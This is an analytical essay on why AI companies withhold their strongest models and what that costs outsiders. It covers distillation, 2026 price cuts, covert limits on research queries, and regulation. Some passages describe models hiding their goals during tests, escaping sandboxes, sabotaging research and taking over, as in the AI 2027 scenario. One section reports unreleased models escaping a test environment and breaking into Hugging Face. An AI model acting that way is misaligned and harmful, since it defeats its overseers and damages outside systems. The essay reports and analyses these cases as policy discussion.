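The third reason is that the American government might want early access for its own agencies and might later use access as a bargaining tool with other countries. Leicht imagined a new model going to security agencies first, then to trusted defenders, then to vetted companies. Most people would get full access only when the next generation was already on its way.

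Events since then have supported some of this. The government took Fable offline in June and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Leicht was too pessimistic about computing power, at least for 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much per token as Fable 5.1, although Woolf considered Opus 5.5 the better model. Copying led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards and ban accounts, but both continued to sell very strong models to the public.

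In July, technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz made a commercial case for withholding in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. He argued that the right choice depends on the size of a company's lead. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high price. If several companies are roughly level, they should sell products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead, as Anthropic and OpenAI had, might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't yet match.

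This differs from the earlier example, in which a short lead made withholding worse, because Kantrowitz is thinking of income that outlasts the lead. Customers who have moved their work into a company's product may stay after other models catch up. Suppose withholding lets the company build products that earn 4 a month after a competitor catches up, instead of 2. Even if that happens after three months, the company earns 3 × 6 + 9 × 4 = 54 over the year, more than the 48 it would get by releasing the model.

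But a company can sell its best model and build products too. If it could earn the same lasting income that way, its total would be 66. For withholding to be more profitable, it has to make the products more successful by keeping other software makers from using the same model. According to The Decoder, Claude Code overtook both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue while Cursor was an Anthropic customer, so Anthropic evidently didn't need to withhold its models from Cursor to overtake it.

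Stratechery nevertheless expects Anthropic to restrict its API over time, sell its models' abilities through its own products, and cite safety as the reason. It argues that once copying has made models interchangeable, the lasting profit goes to whoever deals directly with the user. Kantrowitz concedes that stopping API sales of the best models would probably destroy much of a company's revenue just as it prepares to go public.

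Altman rejected the idea in an interview that same month. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power over AI "terrifying". TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* contrasts this with Amodei's warnings about the dangers of Mythos. Altman also had a business reason to favour broad access, since OpenAI sells it. But Leicht notes that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.5-cyber, a model for security work, and it later held back Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most customers.

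### Keeping a research tool from rivals

When a company withholds its best model, rivals can't train their own models on its outputs or use it for their research. Alibaba, for instance, used Claude to help study new model designs. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to block this use of Fable 5 while selling the model for almost everything else.

The system card described safeguards against requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar protection. It also did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

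These safeguards would make Fable give worse answers without the customer knowing, whereas its other filters openly switch the customer to a weaker model. Stratechery quotes the methods, which included altering the customer's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret withdrawal of access "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else.

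Howard's objection weakens the safety argument but doesn't defeat it. If Anthropic kept using the model for its own research, the limits couldn't slow AI development as a whole, though they might still have slowed developers who took fewer precautions. But a rival could switch to another company's model, and because the limits were secret, an honest researcher couldn't tell whether an answer was poor because the problem was hard or because the model was deliberately limited.

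Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the limits but made them visible, so that Opus 4.8 would answer these requests and the customer would get a notice. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. Anthropic instead applied the same limits to Opus 5.5 in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*.

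The limits came at a bad time for Anthropic's relations with its customers. In April it had launched Claude Design, which competed with its partner Figma, a design company. Figma's chief executive complained that Anthropic had not been candid about its plans. *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, says some founders then began moving in earnest to cheaper open-weight models because they feared Anthropic would use its position to take their customers.

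Fable increased this distrust. Developers worried that Anthropic might also restrict requests about ordinary AI features in their apps, and companies with sensitive data disliked that Anthropic stored their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic said it needed these measures to stop foreign adversaries from misusing the model, and it said it would not train on the stored data.

The report relies on interviews, so it doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost. When Fable came out, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, but that growth came before customers had time to react to Fable. A customer who suspects that the best model will go only to Anthropic's own products has a reason to prepare a substitute long before leaving.

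Rivals that can no longer train on the best model's outputs or use it for research may also put more effort into their own methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a company with less computing power to catch up. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, reproduce the leaders' innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first could take it past the leaders, but the other two can bring it close enough to make overtaking easier.

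Withholding could therefore slow a rival at first by limiting what it can copy, but make it a stronger competitor later if it responds by developing its own methods. Nobody has measured whether this happens. Rivals who copy already do a great deal of their own research, so they might not be able to do much more.

### The price war of 2026

Customers with ordinary tasks often don't need the best model. In June 2026 Fable cost about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*. Some customers kept expensive models for difficult work and used cheap open-weight ones for the rest, which cut their bills by up to 95%.

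A company that withholds its best model gives up the difficult work that customers will pay most for, and has to compete with much cheaper models for ordinary tasks. Competition for those tasks grew quickly. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in July when Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released models that threatened the leaders' prices. In October, Meta also released a free alternative, Muse Spark Open.

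OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% on July 30. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that the company also cut the price of its mid-tier model by 20% but did not change the flagship's. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

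By the end of September, the cuts had reached larger models. These are Woolf's figures for the price of a million tokens, first for text the customer sends and then for text the model writes:

| Model line | Price in June or July | Price at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Luna (OpenAI) | $1 and $6 | $0.10 and $0.50 |
| Sol (OpenAI) | $5 and $30 | $2 and $10 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | $5 and $25 | $4 and $20 |
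| Fable (Anthropic) | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

The September prices are for newer versions. Fable's price seems unchanged, but Anthropic cut by 75% what it charges for rereading earlier parts of a conversation. Those charges make up most of the bill for long programming tasks, so Woolf estimates that such work became 70–75% cheaper.

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices partly in response to each other. A developer can often switch between their models by changing one setting. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from their models. But greater efficiency explains some of the cuts, and total spending through Vercel, a large reseller of model access, rose between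 April and October even as its average price per token fell by more than half.

Before the autumn, most of the improvement in value had come from new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year, and the rest of the decline came from better models at similar prices. So a company that stops releasing better models soon looks expensive, even if its prices stay the same.

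This makes the 6 a month in the earlier example look optimistic. If cheap rivals reduced it to 4 while the best model could still earn 10, withholding would be worthwhile only if an internal model stayed unmatched four times as long as a released one, instead of twice as long. The company could protect its income by improving the public model, but that would also give copiers a better model to copy.

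In September both Anthropic and OpenAI improved their cheaper models. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed as well as Fable 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra, at a fifth of the price per token, and Woolf found the two models comparable in performance. Copiers could therefore pay much less to query a model nearly as good as the best one on sale. A company that wanted to keep its public models much weaker than its internal ones would have had to let competitors sell better models for less.

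Customers don't all leave when a rival's model gets a similar test score, though. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that use of both open and closed models grew after R1 came out, although some American companies moved work to Chinese models. Kimi K3 was expensive and, given its speed and the number of tokens it used, offered no clear saving over other frontier models. Income might therefore fall more slowly than in the twelve-month example, which would favour releasing the best model.

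A company can also use a small model against copiers without withholding the large one. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses a market with one established company and one copier. Each customer has a number between 0 and 1 for how much they care about quality. They multiply each model's quality by this number, subtract its price, and buy the model with the highest result, or nothing if every result is negative.

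In one example, the company's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, while the copy has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15. If the amount customers will pay per unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company at first sells to 40% of them and earns 0.24 per potential customer. After the copier arrives, the company sells to only 10% and earns 0.06. The copier sells to 60%, many of whom had bought nothing before, and earns 0.09 before paying for its queries.

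Now the company distils a small model of its own, with the same quality and price as the copy, at a cost of 0.01 per potential customer. Sen and colleagues assume that customers prefer the established company when two offers are equal, so the copier loses all its customers. The company's income rises to 0.06 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.14. The company has recovered less than half of what it lost to copying, but copying is no longer profitable.

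The threat of this response might be enough. A copier that expected it would make a worse model, or one with fewer customers, so that launching a competing model to take its business wouldn't be worth the cost. The lower that cost, the less the copier can earn without provoking a launch. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the copier stays out of the market and customers have only the expensive model.

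OpenAI's cut to Luna resembles this strategy because a leading company used a small, cheap model to compete with a follower. But copiers can still query the flagship, since this defence makes copying less profitable without making it harder. Sen and colleagues also find that copying first rises and then falls as the company raises its price, because a poor copy can compete with a very expensive model on price alone. A company that cuts a high price may therefore lead copiers to query its model more.

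Their model leaves out the copier's own reinforcement learning and assumes that a copy can never be better than the original. It also assumes that a copier leaves the market when it can no longer make a profit. But several of the accused companies give away their models' weights, and a copier might accept losses to win users or to serve its government's aims. Three months after OpenAI cut the price of Luna, DeepSeek was still releasing new versions of its own small model.

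## What does the gap cost people outside the company?

A company that keeps its best model from copiers also keeps it from customers, safety researchers and most of the government, who then have little chance to find out what it can do or whether it is safe. Some critics want companies to release their best models sooner. Others would accept a gap between internal and public models if outsiders could check how companies use the internal ones.

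### The argument for a small gap

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, published *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post argues that companies shouldn't delay releasing a model unless they also slow its development and internal use. It is about delays for safety, but most of the argument applies whatever the company's reason for withholding the model.

Employees at AI companies use a model for AI research, where it helps build a better model that then replaces it. Once a model does nearly all of this research, its goals largely determine the goals of its successors. If it has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a few people at the company, its successors probably will too.

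A safety check at release would then come too late. A model capable of seizing power might behave well in tests to hide its goals, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape from the company's computers. In the AI 2027 scenario, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and nobody can intervene when its descendant kills everyone in 2030.

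The argument so far supports caution about internal use, but a company could accept all of it and still release nothing. The case for release also depends on outsiders being able to do some good with the model. The post argues that a wide gap lets AI advance faster than society can understand it, concentrates power in the company, and deprives outsiders of a tool for safety research. Giving access only to selected partners, as with Mythos, would miss most of the benefits, because wide use reveals what a model can do and makes the public aware of it.

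The Fable case gives this premise some support. Anthropic made its secret limits on Fable visible because outside researchers objected, but it did not remove them. Outsiders would have had much less information about an internal model, which may not have a public system card.

### Misuse, copying and the value of a lead

According to the post, delaying a release probably reduces catastrophic misuse for some weeks or months, though the risk from Mythos-level models is quite low. The post describes the benefit over one to five years as less certain, because gradual release shows people which dangers to prepare for and gives more defenders access to the technology. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than hacking, but a company can make its model refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering many defenders.

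A company could also keep its public models permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders with special access always have a large advantage. The post treats this as a serious strategy for preventing misuse, but objects that it would require discipline and cost a lot of money. The strategy could also leave society unprepared if the public models suddenly improved.

Rivals can copy a public model by distilling it, or use it in their own research, which speeds up AI development and shrinks the leading company's advantage. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, but says the benefits probably outweigh it. It suggests that companies might block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable.

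How much a longer lead helps safety depends on how the company uses it. A company six months ahead can test a model for three months and still be in front. If it uses all six months for faster research, the lead doesn't make anyone safer, and outsiders have had less chance to see what is coming.

The post concludes, though far from confidently, that policies which delay release do more harm than good. Delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. But for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the post proposes that companies release a model before using it for their own research, the reverse of the usual order.

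In November 2026 Anthropic slowed both its releases and its internal work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model and, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), stopped newly trained models that advance the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety research. But the pause on releases lasts until Anthropic gets better at spotting misuse, which could take much longer than 14 days, so the gap may widen even though internal work has slowed.

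### Harm before release

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. It argues that safety tests before release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research. A company can remove some of these dangers by not using the model, but thieves can still take the weights for as long as they exist.

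KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's unreleased models escaped an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No customer was involved, so withholding the models did not prevent the harm.

Anthropic agrees with METR's basic point. Its spokesperson told Mills in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. A company that withholds a model to stop copying therefore still has to show that its own use of the model is safe.

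METR wants companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, protect the weights, monitor what employees and AI agents do, and tell the public how they manage the risks. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. It doesn't conclude that companies should release their models sooner, and it concedes that secrecy gives some security. But it thinks people can benefit from knowing about a model they can't use. For instance, if they know that a company can generate photorealistic images of any scene, they can be more suspicious of the images they see.

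### What researchers and the public miss

Outside safety researchers want to use the best models as well as know about them. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from July 2026, argues that getting this access should be one of their top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. It expects public models to lag three to six months behind internal ones, and says the same lag will be a bigger disadvantage as AI progress accelerates.

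Let $U(t)$ be how many times faster the best model at time $t$ makes research. If outsiders' models are $\delta$ months old, insiders have an advantage of

$$\frac{U(t)}{U(t-\delta)}$$

If $U$ doubles every six months, a three-month lag always gives insiders an advantage of about 1.4. If the doublings come faster and faster, the advantage grows even though the lag doesn't. The essay uses forecasts from the AI Futures Project for software research:

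| Date | Speed-up with the best internal model | Speed-up with a model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 |

These are forecasts of an extremely rapid acceleration, and the argument is much weaker if it doesn't happen. According to the essay, the table probably also overstates the difference, because outsiders will often work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. In the discussion below the essay, one researcher argues that broad access matters regardless of the exact figures, because most people who work on AI safety, including many who now work for competitors, will probably be outside the leading company when the work matters most.

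Filters can also create a gap, even when the model is on sale. Several researchers said filters were a serious obstacle in reply to the essay, which had doubted this. One said that cybersecurity filters had been a huge problem for work on keeping AI systems under control. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR an unfiltered GPT-5.6 Sol to test before release.

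Outside researchers' job becomes even harder when a company withholds a large model and releases a smaller one distilled from it, because they could test the smaller model thoroughly and still miss a danger in the larger one. Researchers who study Fable, by contrast, learn a good deal about Mythos because the underlying model is the same.

The rest of the public also has to adapt to new models. In July, The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warned that if regulators held back several generations of advances as large as Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power, and the sudden improvement when the models came out would cause chaos. It preferred an evaluation period followed by a staggered release, with technical experts rather than politicians running both.

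A company can avoid the sudden jump by steadily improving its public model while keeping it behind the internal one. The public then sees the same progress a few months late, unless a competitor releases an equally good model first. But this doesn't reduce the concentration of power, because the company still has a better model than everyone else.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, warns that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the few months that now separate the leading companies could leave the leader with systems far beyond anyone else's. The police and the military might then depend on that one company, or it might keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. As with the researchers' lag, the danger depends on how sharply progress accelerates.

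### Which legal duties begin at release?

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (amended text in New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) are similar laws for the largest AI developers. New York's governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also covers the most capable general-purpose models.

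| Law | Duties that begin at release | Duties that also reach internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Published safety framework, confidential risk summaries (normally every three months), incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing risks, documenting safety tests, reporting serious incidents | Disputed |

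Both state laws treat a model as deployed once the company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So a restricted release like that of Mythos seems to count as deployment, because the partners used the model for their own security work. Giving a model to METR for testing would not count. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists both laws among those that could delay releases, but a company can put the required report in its system card, so the extra delay may be small.

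The safety framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use and how it protects unreleased weights. But the public doesn't see the regular summaries of those risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements late in the process. A company therefore has to publish a risk report on a model only if it deploys it, which is a small extra incentive to withhold. Under the incident rules, the theft of a model's weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident unless it results in death or injury.

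It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service and some systems whose output people use in the EU, which could include internal ones. But it exempts AI made solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that uses its internal model to train a commercial one might struggle to argue that the internal model is solely for research.

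A European Commission official said in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). In December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). On the official's reading, though, the Commission would apply the rules to such a failure only after a model had escaped.

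### How much would each remedy help copiers?

Most of the proposed remedies would give outsiders more information about internal models or more access to them. Their cost in protection from copying depends mainly on how many people could collect the best model's answers:

| Remedy | What a copier could gain |
|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | Nothing directly |
| Reports on internal models | Clues about what is possible, but no answers to train on |
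| Evaluators working inside the company | Very little if their work stays on the company's computers |
| Access for outside researchers | Little from dozens of researchers, possibly a full training set from thousands |
| Limit on the gap | A better public model, or an earlier start |
| Duty to sell every model used internally | The best model's answers |

Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors. The wait restricts only the company's own use of the model, so it doesn't help copiers. It also addresses the AI Futures Project's main worry by giving people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had given no thought to who would watch the regulators, according to Freedom Bunker.

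Companies could also report on the models they withhold and keep almost all of the protection against theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), proposed that companies publish their internal models' test scores once the scores pass a certain level. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they don't think they are endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but expects the Chinese government to know most of them anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already covers the unreleased Model 2, though Anthropic decides what the public version leaves out.

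Outside evaluators could check whether such reports are accurate. In September Amodei proposed giving them permanent, employee-like access so that they could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *We must slow the pace* (2026) in Financial Express. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. They can report problems, but a small team can't replace the much larger number of researchers who might study a public model.

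Kokotajlo would go further and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. If 1% of them secretly worked for a copier and each sent 20 ordinary-looking requests a day, they would reach Anthropic's 10,000-transcript threshold for a successful attack in five days. With 50 researchers, one of whom is dishonest, it would take 500 days. Small groups are therefore much safer, but the risk also depends on the type of access. Researchers may want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings, which can reveal more than ordinary answers do.

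Limiting the gap reduces protection against copying by the same proportion. In the earlier worked example, a 15-point gap lowered the copier's score by 13.5 points, and a 5-point limit would shrink that effect to 4.5 points. The limit could instead be set in weeks. Anthropic released Fable 15 weeks after it first used Mythos internally, so a six-week limit would have let copiers start nine weeks earlier. Regulators would also have to decide what to measure. A limit based on general ability might miss a gap in AI research, the skill that worries critics most and the one where Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was clearest.

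Of these remedies, Cotra's proposal would do the most to stop a company from keeping the most powerful AI for itself. It would remove the gap by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and a third party would verify that they comply. It would also leave the least protection from copying, because copiers could query the best model and the company would have to rely on filters, hidden reasoning and account bans. The law would have to limit prices, or a company could comply by charging more than anyone would pay. If a model were too dangerous to sell, the company couldn't use it internally either.
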